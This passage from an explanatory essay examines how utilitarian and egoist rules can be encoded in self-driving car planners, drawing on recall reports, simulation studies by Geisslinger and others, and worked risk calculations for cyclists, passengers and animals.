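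Damage to the power grid is harder to value because a car may detect a pole without knowing whether it carries a street lamp or the supply to a hospital. Maps could mark critical equipment, but a planner that predicts only a few seconds ahead can't account for the effects of a power cut. Adding a fixed penalty for hitting marked equipment would probably be the best available substitute for predicting those effects.

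### Objects the car misclassifies

A value attached to a type of object is useful only if the car identifies the type correctly. On 21 May 2024 a Waymo car without passengers hit a wooden utility pole in a Phoenix alley while pulling over at low speed. Nobody was hurt, and the car suffered some damage. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists conditions that together could lead to such a collision:

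- The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard road edge between it and the surface the car could drive on.
- The perception system gave it a low "damage score".
- It was in the car's intended path.
- No other object nearby would have made the car keep clear.

The recall covered 672 vehicles. Waymo changed how the software responds to poles and added hard road edges to its maps. The report does not define the damage score, so it is unclear whether it measures damage to the car, the object or people. It does show that a company has used such scores in cars on public roads, and that a wrong score contributed to a collision. The new map edges are a sensible addition because they do not depend on the score.

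Mistaking a person for a thing is much worse. Chen and colleagues recount the official investigation of a fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber test car detected a pedestrian about six seconds before the collision, but its software kept switching between classifying her as "vehicle", "bicycle" and "unknown", and never produced a reasonable plan to avoid her.

A planner can guard against this by giving weight to every type the object might be:

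expected cost = Σ P(type k) × cost of hitting type k.

Suppose that an object is 99% likely to be an empty box and 1% likely to be a crouching child, who would have a 20% chance of dying if the car hit her. At $13 million per statistical life, the possible child adds 0.01 × 0.2 × $13 million = $26,000 to the expected cost of hitting the object. The planner should therefore treat the object as expensive to hit. If it used only the most likely type, it would treat the object as an empty box and drive into it.

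Mistaking an object for a person can also be dangerous. In the Wall Street Journal article *How Will Self-Driving Cars Learn to Make Life-and-Death Choices?*, Berk (2024) reports that cars can have trouble telling people from mannequins, humanoid delivery robots and pictures on street advertisements. Braking hard for a poster could cause a rear-end collision.

### Animals

Animals differ from property because many of them can suffer. A utilitarian who counts all well-being has to count a dog's pain as well as its owner's grief. The philosopher Peter Singer told Berk that the goal should be to minimise harm to all animals, human and nonhuman. He worries that programmers will favour humans and their pets, although he would prefer that compromise to giving animals no weight. He also wants experts and regulators, rather than the market, to guide the decision.

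The Ethics Commission places animals between people and things. Preventing injury to people comes before animal welfare, but if the car can rule out personal injury, protecting "highly developed animals" comes before simple, calculable property damage. The commission doesn't say which animals are highly developed. If an engineer applied the injury condition literally, animals would never get priority over property, because every sudden manoeuvre carries some risk to people. This rule also needs a threshold below which risk counts as negligible.

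Valuing animals at their market price produces odd results. A pedigree dog would count, but a fox would count for nothing because it has no market price. An animal's price can also be far below the cost of treating its injuries. After a Waymo car struck a small dog in San Francisco, the vet's bill was estimated at over 300,000 kronor, according to *Koppla husdjuren*, a Swedish news report from Dagens PS. The owners reportedly couldn't afford it and had the dog put down.

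An engineer can instead ask how much risk to people is acceptable to save an animal. Even a modest value for the animal implies a considerable risk. At $13 million per statistical life, a planner that values sparing a dog at $1,000 will accept up to a 1 in 13,000 chance of killing a person to do it. Suppose braking for the dog carries a 1 in a million risk of killing someone and swerving carries a 1 in 5,000 risk. The expected cost is $13 for braking and $2,600 for swerving, so the car brakes but does not swerve. If a truck is following closely, braking may also be too dangerous.

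Size matters because a collision with a moose or a deer can kill the people in the car. A moose is therefore more like the fuel tanker than like a cat, and human safety alone can justify avoiding it. Waymo describes a similar approach. David Margines, its director of product management, told Berk that for large animals the company prioritises reducing potential human injury through avoidance manoeuvres. For small ones, such as chipmunks and birds, he said the software accounts for the fact that braking or evasive action can itself be dangerous. Berk also raises the case of porcupines, foxes and pets, but the article gives no answer from Waymo.

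Pets have since become a public issue for Waymo, one of whose cars killed a cat called KitKat in San Francisco in 2025. Waymo says the cat ran under the car as it was pulling away, according to *האתגר המפתיע של המונית האוטונומית של מאסק*, an October 2026 report in the Israeli newspaper Globes. If that is correct, valuing cats more highly would not have saved KitKat unless the car could also detect an animal underneath it. Dagens PS reports disagreement over whether a human driver could have reacted differently in this case and in the dog's.

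Tesla has also described its difficulty as one of detection. On 3 October 2026, Elon Musk announced on X that the company's robotaxis in Austin would run until 11 p.m. instead of 10 p.m. In *Elon Musk Says Gray Kittens Are Grounding Tesla Robotaxis At Night*, Potter quotes his explanation that the main remaining problem was avoiding running over pets that are hard to see, such as "grey kittens on grey tarmac in the dark". In *Elon Musk calls Waymo cars ‘pet destroyers’*, Price (2026) reports that he attacked Waymo nine days later while promoting an update meant to detect animals at night. The insult comes from a competitor and is not evidence that Waymo's cars hit more animals per mile.

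Shorter hours reduce revenue and convenience, but they protect animals without requiring any car to swerve. Better detection helps whatever value is placed on animals, because a car that detects a cat earlier can slow down gently. But neither Margines nor Musk said how much risk their cars would impose on people to save an animal detected too late for gentle braking.

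## Writing the utilitarian rule

If everyone counts as one and only risks to people are at stake, the utilitarian rule fits on a single line. For each trajectory u, the planner calculates

U(u) = R₁(u) + R₂(u) + … + Rₙ(u),

where Rᵢ is the risk to person i, and drives the trajectory with the lowest U.

Suppose the car can take either of two paths past a cyclist, with a van oncoming. The car and the van each carry one person, and the numbers in this example are invented.

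| Road user | Path A | Path B |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Cyclist | 0.009 | 0.002 |
| Van driver | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Total | 0.011 | 0.008 |

The rule selects path B because the cyclist's risk falls by 0.007, while the other two people's risks rise by a total of 0.004. Path B quadruples the passenger's risk and doubles the van driver's. If risk means the probability of a serious injury, a thousand such encounters would seriously injure about 11 people on path A and 8 on path B.

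The result depends on how many people are in the vehicles. With a second passenger in the car at the same risk, both totals are 0.012 and the paths tie. With a third, path A has the lower total, 0.013 against 0.016 for path B. A planner that counts each vehicle as one road user takes path B however many people are in the car.

### Dividing by the number of road users

Geisslinger and colleagues call the minimising of overall risk the Bayes principle, and they use the average instead of the total:

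J_B(u) = U(u) / n,

where n is the number of road users. The two paths then score 0.0037 and 0.0027. Within one scene n is the same for every path, so the division cannot change their order. The researchers' reason for dividing is that the score should stay in the same range whether the car meets two road users or 20.

But the planner adds this score to penalties related to speed and comfort, so dividing by n can change which path it chooses. Suppose path B is slower and the delay adds a penalty of 0.002. If the planner uses total risk, it still chooses path B, which scores 0.010 against 0.011 for path A. If it uses average risk, it chooses path A, which scores 0.0037 against 0.0047 for path B. Tripling the weight on risk would correct this only in scenes with three road users. If 27 people are sitting safely outside a café, n rises to 30 and path B's advantage in risk shrinks from 0.001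 to 0.0001. The car would therefore endanger the cyclist for a smaller saving of time on a busy street than on a quiet one.

A utilitarian has no reason to want that, since the people at the café don't make the cyclist's injury any less bad. The plain total is the better choice for weighing risk against delay. The collective risk cost in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* has the same drawback, because it divides by twice the number of other road users.

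Averaging also keeps the paths in the same order only if the planner uses one list of people for all of them. If it counts only the people near each path, a path with a total of 0.010 and five people nearby averages 0.002. It then ranks ahead of a path with a total of 0.008 and two people nearby, which averages 0.004.

### Equality and the worst-off

A low total can include a high risk to one person. Geisslinger illustrates this with two options for two people. In the first, one person has a 50% chance of the worst possible harm and the other is safe. In the second, both have a 50% chance of harm 0.6. The totals are 0.5 and 0.6, so the utilitarian rule puts the whole risk on one person, and many people would prefer the second option. For this reason the planner has an equality term, which is the average difference in risk between two road users:

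J_E(u) = (sum of |Rᵢ(u) − Rⱼ(u)| over all pairs) / (number of pairs).

On path A the three differences are 0.008, 0.008 and 0, averaging 0.0053. On path B they are 0.002, 0.002 and 0, averaging 0.0013. So in this scene equality also favours path B.

The ego vehicle has an incomplete view of other people's risks, so Geisslinger compares the risks of single collisions rather than each road user's combined risk. An example is comparing the car's risk from hitting the cyclist with the cyclist's risk from being hit.

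The equality term would be a bad rule by itself. Geisslinger gives the example of a choice between certain, maximal harm to two people and a 10% chance of a harm of 0.1 to one of them. The first option scores better on the equality term because both people face the same harm.

The other addition gives grave injuries separate attention, since the risk formula can rate them the same as slight but likelier ones. For this, Geisslinger and colleagues borrow the maximin principle from the philosopher John Rawls, which judges an arrangement by how its worst-off member fares. Their term is

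J_M(u) = (the highest Hᵢ(u))^γ, with γ ≥ 1.

It ignores probability, so "worst-off" means the person who could suffer the worst injury, however unlikely that injury is. Harm is usually a much larger number than risk, and the exponent γ shrinks it to a comparable size.

The choice of γ can determine the path. Suppose that the worst possible harm is 0.3 on path A, to the cyclist, and 0.5 on path B, to the passenger. With a weight of 1 on each term, the scores in thousandths are:

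| Term | Path A | Path B |
|---|---|---|
| Average risk | 3.67 | 2.67 |
| Equality | 5.33 | 1.33 |
| Worst-off, γ = 7 | 0.22 | 7.81 |
| Sum with γ = 7 | 9.22 | 11.81 |
| Worst-off, γ = 8 | 0.07 | 3.91 |
| Sum with γ = 8 | 9.07 | 7.91 |

The car takes path A if γ is 7 and path B if γ is 8. Geisslinger set γ empirically, so that the worst-off term would be about as large as the others on average. That is a reasonable way to scale a number, but it gives no moral reason to put the cyclist at risk instead of the passenger.

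The full risk score is

J_Risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − w_B J_R,

where each w is a weight and J_R is the discount for people who caused the danger. Anyone who works from the preprint should know that its equation 7 has a misprint. The last term there is w_B J_B, which would cancel the first, so a planner built from it would ignore overall risk. The surrounding text makes clear that the last term should be the responsibility term. Geisslinger's thesis prints it correctly and includes the division by n that the discount needs.

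*Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025), by other researchers, uses the first three terms to train driving software by trial and error.

### A maximum acceptable risk

The planner applies its risk ceiling, R_max, before it scores the paths. With a ceiling of 0.005 for each person, the cyclist's risk of 0.009 rules out path A. With a ceiling of 0.003, both paths fail, and the car takes whichever has the better risk score, no matter how slow it is.

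The ceiling on risk is needed because the score alone would let a car accept danger to avoid delay. In one of Geisslinger's simulations, a car follows a slow scooter on a rural road with a stream of oncoming trucks. The further the car's speed falls below its target, the more risk it will accept to get past, and without a ceiling it overtakes. With the ceiling, R_max, set at one ten-millionth, it stays behind, although it has no rule about scooters or safe distances. This works only if the planner looks far enough ahead. With a horizon of one second instead of two, the car may start to overtake before the planner can predict the danger.

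Geisslinger and colleagues also value the ceiling because it is transparent. It is a single number, so people who know nothing about cost functions can argue about whether it is too high.

### Results from 2,000 simulated scenarios

Geisslinger's thesis reports how much harm each term produces when a planner uses it alone, and how much the combination produces. These results come from a separate run from the one in the 2022 paper, which weighted all the terms equally. The thesis took its weights from an online survey of 247 people, who each answered nine questions about dividing invented risks between two strangers. The average weights were 0.53 for overall risk, 0.35 for the worst-off and 0.12 for equality. For about 81% of participants, some set of weights could reproduce all nine answers, compared with about 7% for random answers. The sample was 80% male and mostly German, so the averages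 are a weak guide to what the public wants.

The table adds up the harm from every collision in the 2,000 scenarios. The figure for all others includes pedestrians and cyclists, whom the thesis calls vulnerable road users. The responsibility discount was left out, as in the 2022 comparison.

| Planner | Ego vehicle | All others | Vulnerable road users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall risk only | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
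| Equality only | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Worst-off only | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |
| All three combined | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| No risk term | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |

The purely utilitarian planner caused the least harm overall, as expected. Compared with the selfish planner, it cut harm to vulnerable road users by more than half and raised harm to the ego vehicle by only 4%. Harm to people in other vehicles, calculated by subtracting harm to vulnerable road users from harm to all others, rose from 3.16 to 4.00, so total harm fell by only about 4%.

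Adding the two fairness terms made very little difference. The combined planner caused 0.31 more total harm than the utilitarian one and 0.08 less harm to vulnerable road users. A harm of 1 corresponds to one serious injury that is certain to happen, so a single collision could account for both differences. On this evidence, a builder who wants to protect pedestrians and cyclists gets almost all of the benefit from minimizing total harm alone.

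A planner that used the worst-off term by itself caused almost as much harm as one with no risk term, and more harm to vulnerable road users than the selfish planner. This is probably because the term ignores how likely each crash is, so the planner chooses a likely crash over a slightly worse one that would almost never happen.

Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, warns that an improvement in the total can hide a shift of risk onto vulnerable road users. In the table, for example, the selfish planner has a much lower total than the equality planner but does almost four times as much harm to vulnerable road users.

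The ceiling had a larger effect than the fairness terms. Geisslinger added it to the combined planner, whose total harm without a ceiling was 15.21:

| R_max | Total harm |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 14.13 |
| 0.0001 | 13.32 |
| 0.00001 | 12.00 |
| 0.000001 | 12.73 |

The best setting reduced harm by 21%, and each group's share hardly changed. The reduction is probably partly due to the planner ignoring speed once every trajectory exceeds the ceiling, so a heavier weight on risk might achieve some of the same reduction. The strictest ceiling did slightly worse than the next strictest. Geisslinger attributes this to the simulated traffic, which will drive into a car that slows down or stops.

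These figures are not accident rates, because many of the scenarios were designed to be dangerous. The winning planners in a 2023 competition on the same simulation platform solved only 36% of the scenarios in one phase and 50% in the other. The simulation also inflates the ego vehicle's harm, because only that vehicle can hit fixed objects or the edge of the road. The Technical University of Munich, where the researchers developed the planner, announced that it would test the software in real traffic with a research vehicle called EDGAR (TUM, 2023).

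### Three policies in one crash

Geisslinger and colleagues' planner distributes risk all the time. By contrast, de Moura, Chatila and colleagues (2020), in *Ethical decision making for autonomous vehicles*, use moral theory only when every available action leads to a collision. They compare three policies:

- The utilitarian policy takes the action with the lowest total expected harm.
- The contractarian policy, which also comes from Rawls, starts from the action that spreads harm most equally. It then reduces the largest harm as far as it can without making anybody else worse off than under that action.
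- The egalitarian policy multiplies each road user's expected harm by a measure of how unequal it is, and takes the action with the lowest sum.

In the simulated scene, two pedestrians step into the road. The car swerves into the opposite lane, where another vehicle is directly ahead. It hits a pedestrian under all three policies, but at different speeds. The table gives the expected harms of each policy's chosen action and the collision speed.

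| Policy | Car | Pedestrian 1 | Pedestrian 2 | Other vehicle | Total | Impact speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.36 | 3.90 | 0 | 0.69 | 4.96 | 3.1 m/s |
| Contractarian | 0.38 | 4.38 | 4.00 | 0.73 | 9.49 | 4.0 m/s |
| Egalitarian | 0.43 | 4.91 | 4.60 | 0.82 | 10.77 | 4.5 m/s |

The egalitarian policy made an indefensible choice, because it rejected an action with lower expected harm to all four parties. The rejected action's expected harms were 0.39 to the car, 4.69 and 0 to the two pedestrians, and 0.74 to the other vehicle. The published scores, 50.00 for the rejected action and 46.05 for the chosen one, fit a formula that weights each harm by the square of its distance from the average. Endangering the second pedestrian raises the average and brings the first pedestrian's harm closer to it, so the score improves. De Moura and colleagues acknowledge that this policy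 had the worst consequences of the three and suggest that another formula might work better.

The utilitarian result may also depend on treating everyone as equally vulnerable. The researchers measure harm as change of speed multiplied by a vulnerability factor, but in this scene they set the factor to 1 for everybody, so a change of 4 m/s counts the same for a pedestrian as for a driver behind an airbag. With the invented injury curves from the earlier pedestrian example, and one person in each vehicle, the chosen action would cause about 0.06 expected serious injuries, compared with about 0.03 for driving into the other vehicle. A utilitarian car that took vulnerability into account would then spare the pedestrians.

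Limiting ethics to unavoidable crashes also has a drawback, because by then the car has already made the choices that led to the crash. In another variation, the car started to drive around a pedestrian without being able to predict how the manoeuvre would end, and hit a wall. Planning one step further ahead allowed it to find a safe path, but increased the computing time from 60 to 802 seconds.

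De Moura and colleagues recommend none of the three policies. They think a car also needs some absolute rules, because certain actions may be unjustifiable even if they minimise harm.

### Using one person to save others

The law and ethics scholars Kirchmair and Paulo contributed to the debate with *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* (2023), in the journal that had published Geisslinger and colleagues' planner. Their later book on dilemmas involving self-driving cars, which Hölzer reviews, includes a case that directly challenges a utilitarian total.

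The brakes of an empty self-driving car fail as it approaches five pedestrians. The only way to save them is to steer a small self-driving car carrying one passenger into its path. Paulo and Kirchmair think it is permissible to redirect a car away from a larger group, even if it then hits a smaller one. But they think it is wrong to sacrifice the passenger in the small car, because his death would be the means of saving the others. The formula gives the same answer in both cases because it compares one death with five in each.

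Geisslinger and colleagues' planner would not sacrifice the passenger, but only because it leaves out collisions between other road users. It would count the danger to the small car's passenger but not the benefit to the pedestrians. If cars shared their predictions and engineers filled this gap in the data, the planner would drive the small car into the path of the runaway one. A builder who agrees with Paulo and Kirchmair therefore needs an explicit constraint against using people in this way.

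Hölzer doubts that the distinction is sound enough to rely on so heavily. Philosophers have argued for decades about why redirecting is permissible and sacrificing is not, without finding an explanation that convinces most of them. Judith Jarvis Thomson, who made the puzzle famous, later gave up the view that a bystander may redirect the trolley. Hölzer concludes that cars should brake by default in a crash rather than swerve. A utilitarian could accept that as a rule of thumb if braking usually causes the least harm, but not in a case where the car has good evidence that swerving is safer.

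### Penalising people who protect themselves

The earlier case of the two motorcyclists, in which the car hits the one with the helmet, involved an unavoidable crash, but the same problem can arise in ordinary driving. Suppose the cyclist in the two-path scene wears a helmet that halves his harm. His risk falls to 0.0045 on path A and 0.001 on path B. The total becomes 0.0065 for path A and 0.0070 for path B, so the rule switches to path A. Without the helmet, the car would have taken path B and his risk would have been 0.002, so wearing it more than doubles his risk. In this scene, any helmet that reduces harm by between about 43% and 78% leaves him worse off than no helmet.

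If the planner adds the equality term at the same weight as average risk, it chooses path B again, at 4.33 thousandths against 4.50, but with slightly different numbers it would not.

A more dependable remedy, which Evans and colleagues suggested for the motorcyclists, is to leave helmets out of the decision, as Geisslinger and colleagues' injury model already does. In the example, ignoring the helmet means taking path B and accepting 0.0005 of extra risk. For a utilitarian, that is worthwhile only if enough cyclists would give up their helmets in response to cars that took helmets into account. Suppose that a cyclist's yearly risk from all other crashes is 0.004 with a helmet and 0.008 without one. One cyclist who gives up his helmet then adds 0.004 of risk a year, as much as ignoring helmets adds in eight such encounters. But few cyclists would probably know how the cars choose, and if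 none of them changed their habits, a utilitarian would have to let the car use helmet information.

That answer will not satisfy everybody. If a car endangers a cyclist because he took the trouble to protect himself, he has been treated unfairly even if nobody else ever finds out, and the utilitarian total does not count that unfairness.

The problem extends beyond helmets. If the injury model included every vehicle's crash rating, the rule would tend to direct risk towards families who had paid for a safer car.

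### Many small gains against one large risk

Suppose a car can pass close to 25 people at a tram stop, with a risk of 0.001 to each, or close to one cyclist, with a risk of 0.02. The total risk is 0.025 for the people at the tram stop and 0.020 for the cyclist, so under the utilitarian rule the car passes close to the cyclist. The cyclist then bears 20 times the risk that each person at the tram stop would have faced.

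The utilitarian defence is that a thousand such choices would injure about 20 people instead of 25. A second defence is that someone who is alone on a bicycle today may be in the crowd tomorrow, so most people could expect to gain from the rule over a lifetime. This argument depends on people changing places, so it is a poor one for a bicycle courier who spends all day in traffic and is hardly ever at a tram stop.

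The equality term weakens the objection but doesn't remove it. On the total alone, the car passes close to the cyclist when more than 20 people are at the stop. If the equality term is added with the same weight as average risk, the car does so only when there are more than 58, so it no longer passes close to the cyclist when 25 people are waiting.

A ceiling on each person's risk gives firmer protection. A ceiling of 0.01 would prevent the car from exposing the cyclist to the 0.02 risk, however many people are waiting, as long as another path stays below the limit. It leads to some extra expected injuries, which a utilitarian would accept only if the ceiling had other benefits, such as making people more willing to share the road with the cars. Because the ceiling applies to each manoeuvre separately, a courier who meets 50 self-driving cars a day could face a risk just below the limit from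 each of them, and no car's planner would account for the total.

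## Writing the egoist rule

Egoism tells an agent to serve its own interest, but a self-driving car has no well-being and so no interest to serve. Before an engineer can write an egoist rule, somebody has to decide whose interest the car should serve instead and what that interest includes.

### Whose interest the car serves

The egoist rule could serve the passenger, the owner, the company that operates the fleet or the manufacturer. The passenger and the owner are often the same person in a private car but rarely in a robotaxi, where their interests can conflict.

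Suppose a robotaxi with one passenger comes up too fast behind a stopped truck. If it brakes hard in its lane, the passenger has a 1 in 10,000 chance of serious injury. If it scrapes along a row of parked cars instead, nobody gets hurt, but the damage costs the operator $20,000. The passenger is better off with the scrape. If a serious injury would cost the operator $2 million in compensation, braking costs it $200 on average, so an operator that cared only about money would have the car brake. (These numbers are invented.) When the taxi is empty, a rule that minimises risk to passengers scores every trajectory the same, but the operator still has a vehicle to protect.

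The manufacturer's interest matches the passenger's only to the extent that protecting passengers sells cars. *Autonomous Vehicles Business Ethics and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic* (2020) argues that firms typically make decisions to satisfy consumers and so maximise profits, so it is doubtful that they would comply with an ethical restriction that reduces profits. But the same motive can work against passengers if a pedestrian's death would lose the company more sales than a passenger's. According to *Exploring moral algorithm preferences in autonomous vehicle dilemmas*, Mercedes-Benz once said that its self-driving cars would prioritise their passengers in a collision, and critics objected to putting passengers ahead of people such as children on the road. The paper adds that there is not enough evidence that people would buy egoist cars. Survey answers about which car people would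 prefer to ride in don't establish which car they would buy.

Most writers have the egoist car protect its passengers. But egoism is a theory about one agent, so it doesn't specify how to share risk among four people in the same car. Adding up their risks treats them as equals, which is the utilitarian method applied inside the vehicle. A stricter egoist car would protect only the person who ordered the ride, for example by turning so that a side impact hits the other seats. Probably nobody would want to share a taxi programmed this way. Sell (2023) notes in the master's thesis *Ethical Decision-Making in Autonomous Vehicles* that an egoist setting can extend to the passenger's family. This is easy for family members on board, but the car cannot identify relatives outside it, such as a passenger's daughter cycling ahead.

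### What a passenger wants besides safety

"Protect the passengers at any cost" is a poor reading of egoism. A passenger who wanted only to avoid injury on the road would not set off at all. She also wants to arrive. And if her car injures somebody, she may face an investigation, a lawsuit or years of remorse. Egoism concerns her interest as a whole, so all of this belongs in the rule:

C(u) = P(u) + kO(u) + dT(u),

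where P is the total risk to the passengers on trajectory u, O is the total risk to everybody else and T is the delay. The number d is the price of a second's delay. The number k is how bad it is for the passenger if somebody else gets injured, compared with being injured herself. If k is 0.1, injuring a stranger is a tenth as bad for her.

The value of k depends partly on who is legally liable for what the car does. Making the manufacturer liable instead of the passenger lowers the passenger's k and raises the corresponding number for the company, so the passenger and the company would then want different software in the same car.

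The size of k also depends on what counts as self-interest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one family of theories that equates a person's interest with the satisfaction of her desires, usually only those that concern herself. Under that restriction, a passenger's wish to avoid lying awake over the accident counts, but her wish that the cyclist be safe does not. The restriction is necessary because, if every desire counted, an "egoist" car would have to sacrifice a passenger who would gladly die for a stranger, and egoism would no longer rule anything out.

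As the encyclopedia entry points out in discussing the soldier who falls on a grenade, a person may feel guilty only because he already wants to do what is right, and that desire is not about himself. A thorough egoist might therefore feel little guilt, and his k would come mostly from lawsuits. Another theory holds that some things, such as virtue, are good for a person whether or not she wants them. k could then be large, because harming others would make her life worse even if she never minded. According to the entry, this is hard to believe of someone whose preferences all favor ignoring other people's troubles.

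An egoist has reason to spare others because cooperation brings later benefits, but a passenger who dies cannot receive them. The formula does not account for this, because kO keeps growing with the number of people in danger. With k at 0.1 and every harm certain and equal to 1, a car with one passenger would drive off a cliff to avoid killing 11 people, since kO would be 1.1 and the harm to the passenger only 1. An egoist would have to cap kO below the harm assigned to the passenger's own death. The nearest existing model for such a limit is the altruist profile that Evans and colleagues designed, which stops protecting others once the risk to the passengers becomes severe.

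### The pure rule and the passenger weight

The pure egoist rule sets k to zero and ignores delay, so the planner selects the trajectory with the lowest P(u). In the two-path scene, the passenger's risk is 0.001 on path A and 0.004 on path B, so the car takes path A. The cyclist's risk on path A is 0.009, but the car would take the same path even if that risk were 0.9.

A graded rule multiplies the passengers' risk by a passenger weight w and adds everybody else's:

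G(u) = wP(u) + O(u).

When w = 1, this is the utilitarian rule. When w = 0, it counts only the people outside the car. As w grows, its choices approach those of the pure egoist rule.

| Passenger weight | Path A | Path B | The car takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.004 | path B |
| 1 | 0.011 | 0.008 | path B |
| 2 | 0.012 | 0.012 | either |
| 3 | 0.013 | 0.016 | path A |
| 10 | 0.020 | 0.044 | path A |

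The weight at which the choice switches is the risk that path B removes from others divided by the risk that it adds to the passengers:

w = (O(A) − O(B)) / (P(B) − P(A)) = 0.006 / 0.003 = 2.

If each risk is the probability of a serious injury, a thousand such encounters would injure about one passenger and ten other people on path A, and four passengers and four other people on path B. With a weight above 2, the car therefore takes path A, which causes six more injuries to other people to prevent three to passengers. With a weight of 10, the car may cause up to ten injuries outside to prevent one inside.

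Dividing G by w leaves the order of the trajectories unchanged and gives P + O/w, which is the egoist formula from above with k = 1/w and no delay. A weight of 10 therefore suits a passenger for whom injuring a stranger is a tenth as bad as being injured. The graded rule can be justified as a compromise between the two theories or as a careful version of egoism, and the code would be the same. If passengers stopped being liable for accidents, however, a weight based on self-interest should rise, while there would be no reason to change one based on a compromise about how much strangers matter.

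The two forms also behave differently when the sum includes delay. Suppose path B carries a delay penalty of 0.002. If the engineer multiplies the passenger's risk by 1.25, the car chooses path B, which totals 0.0110 against 0.01125 for path A. If he instead multiplies everyone else's risk by 0.8, which is the same ratio, the car chooses path A, which totals 0.0090 against 0.0092 for path B. Raising the passengers' weight makes the car more cautious overall, including on an icy road with nobody else around, while lowering everyone else's makes it less cautious near pedestrians.

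The switching point varies by scene. In the earlier choice between a narrow and a wide gap past a cyclist, the car takes the narrow gap once w exceeds about 1.8. The weight has no effect when one trajectory is safer for everybody, as slowing down often is. An engineer could calculate the switching point for thousands of recorded scenes and examine the choices that change between, say, w = 1 and w = 3. She would learn more from this than from arguing about the weight in the abstract.

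She also has to keep the weight separate from the headcount. In the two-path scene, one passenger with a weight of 3 gives the same scores as three passengers with a weight of 1, so nobody could tell from the manoeuvre whether the car was favouring one passenger or correctly counting three. If the planner applies both the weight and the headcount, three passengers at a weight of 3 count as nine people.

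Estimates of how much harm egoist cars would do vary widely. In Geisslinger's simulations, the egoist planner caused only about 4% more total harm than the utilitarian one. Sell reports a much larger difference from a 2015 study by Kumfer and Burgess, who ran 100,000 simulations of unavoidable crashes. The utilitarian system had the fewest deaths, the next best had nearly three times as many, and the egoist system had more still, the second-highest total. The results probably differ because Geisslinger's scenarios, though often dangerous, are closer to everyday driving. In most traffic, avoiding a crash protects both parties, so even an egoist planner does a great deal for others. Once a crash is unavoidable, somebody has to bear the harm, and the egoist rule consistently puts it on people outside the car.

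### Risk from each road user's position

*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, by Tolksdorf and three co-authors, compares an egoist car with an altruist one and one that balances the two. For every moment of the prediction, the planner estimates two risks for each other road user i. Eᵢ(t) is the risk to the ego vehicle of a collision with i, and Oᵢ(t) is the risk to i of a collision with the ego vehicle. It then minimises one of three costs:

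- **Egoist:** J_e = (w_R / N) × Σ γ(t) Eᵢ(t)
- **Altruist:** J_a = (w_R / N) × Σ γ(t) Oᵢ(t)
- **Collective:** J_c = (J_e + J_a) / 2

The sums cover every moment and every other road user. N is the number of those road users, γ is the discount over time, and w_R sets the importance of risk relative to the car's other aims, such as keeping to its path and speed. These costs correspond to the pure egoist rule, a passenger weight of 0, and a passenger weight of 1, with each vehicle counting as one.

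The planner estimates Oᵢ in a new way. For the risk to itself, the ego vehicle treats its own planned position as known and the other road user's as uncertain. For the risk to the other road user, it does the reverse, assuming that she knows where she is going and expects the ego vehicle to follow roughly its planned path, but cannot be sure. When the car overtakes a driver through her blind spot, she is very unsure where it will go, so cutting in ahead of her gets a high altruist cost even if the egoist cost is low.

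This asymmetry makes sense as a measure of how alarming a manoeuvre is. It is questionable as a measure of danger, because a collision between two vehicles is a single event with one probability, given what the car knows. The other driver's uncertainty makes a crash more likely only if it leads her to do something dangerous or miss a chance to get out of the way. There are good reasons not to frighten people, but a lower altruist cost does not necessarily mean fewer injuries.

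The researchers simulated 683 scenarios: 547 at a T-junction, 71 with merging lanes and 65 based on recorded highway traffic. They ran each one seven times, once with the egoist cost and three times with each of the other two, for which they set other road users' uncertainty about the car to low, moderate or high. They recorded all three costs in every run, whichever one the planner was minimising.

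The collective setting reduced the risk cost to each other road user by 8.4% to 22.3% compared with the egoist setting, depending on the uncertainty, and raised the ego vehicle's own risk cost by 7.5% to 8.7%. These are percentages of different amounts, so they can't be subtracted from each other. The total risk cost was the same or lower under the collective setting. The altruist setting had the highest total because it put the ego vehicle in much more danger without consistently protecting others better than the collective setting did.

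As expected, the collective setting did best on the total, since that is the quantity it minimises. The sizes of the differences and the manoeuvres behind them are more informative. In one T-junction scenario, the egoist car turned left before the approaching traffic arrived, while the other two stopped and let a vehicle pass. The collective car lost little distance by waiting. Over all the T-junction scenarios, it travelled 51.7 to 52.0 metres on average, compared with 52.3 for the egoist car and as little as 46.4 for the altruist one. A passenger with even a slight interest in not hurting others might therefore prefer the collective setting.

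The collective car could also be more assertive than the egoist one. In a merging scenario where the other drivers had low uncertainty about the car, it accelerated into a narrow gap between two vehicles. With moderate or high uncertainty, it slowed down and merged behind them. The researchers explain that low uncertainty concentrates the risk close to the other vehicles, which leaves the car more room. The averaging may also contribute, because the collective formula halves the weight on the car's own risk. If everyone else's risk is small, the total risk term therefore shrinks relative to the penalty for driving slowly.

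The study has several limitations for engineers. The other road users did not react to the ego vehicle, whereas in real traffic drivers would brake for an egoist car that turned in front of them. Their braking would prevent some crashes, but it would also let the car gain by pushing in. The researchers assigned the other road users' uncertainty by hand, using the same multiplier for everyone in a scene, because models that predict how others see the car are still at an early stage. They based severity on kinetic energy instead of injury data. The scenarios were a T-junction, merging lanes and a highway, so engineers can learn little from them about pedestrians, for whom the choice between egoism and impartiality matters most.

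The paper also describes the collective car's small sacrifice as similar to human driving. Its evidence appears to be survey research by Krügel and Uhl, in which a representative sample of people in Germany said how they wanted self-driving cars to manoeuvre. Participants were willing to take some risk themselves to benefit other road users. This suggests that fewer passengers want a purely egoist car than surveys about certain death imply, but the research did not observe how people drive.

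### A selfish mode learned by trial and error

In *Learning to Drive Ethically*, Li and Okhrin trained driving software in an "ethical" and a "selfish" mode with reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions, receives a numerical reward and gradually adjusts itself to earn more. The agent earned rewards for progress, for keeping to a desired speed and for arriving, and lost them for jerky driving, leaving the road and collisions. A separate cost measured risk, and the training problem was to

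maximise expected reward, subject to expected total risk cost ≤ L.

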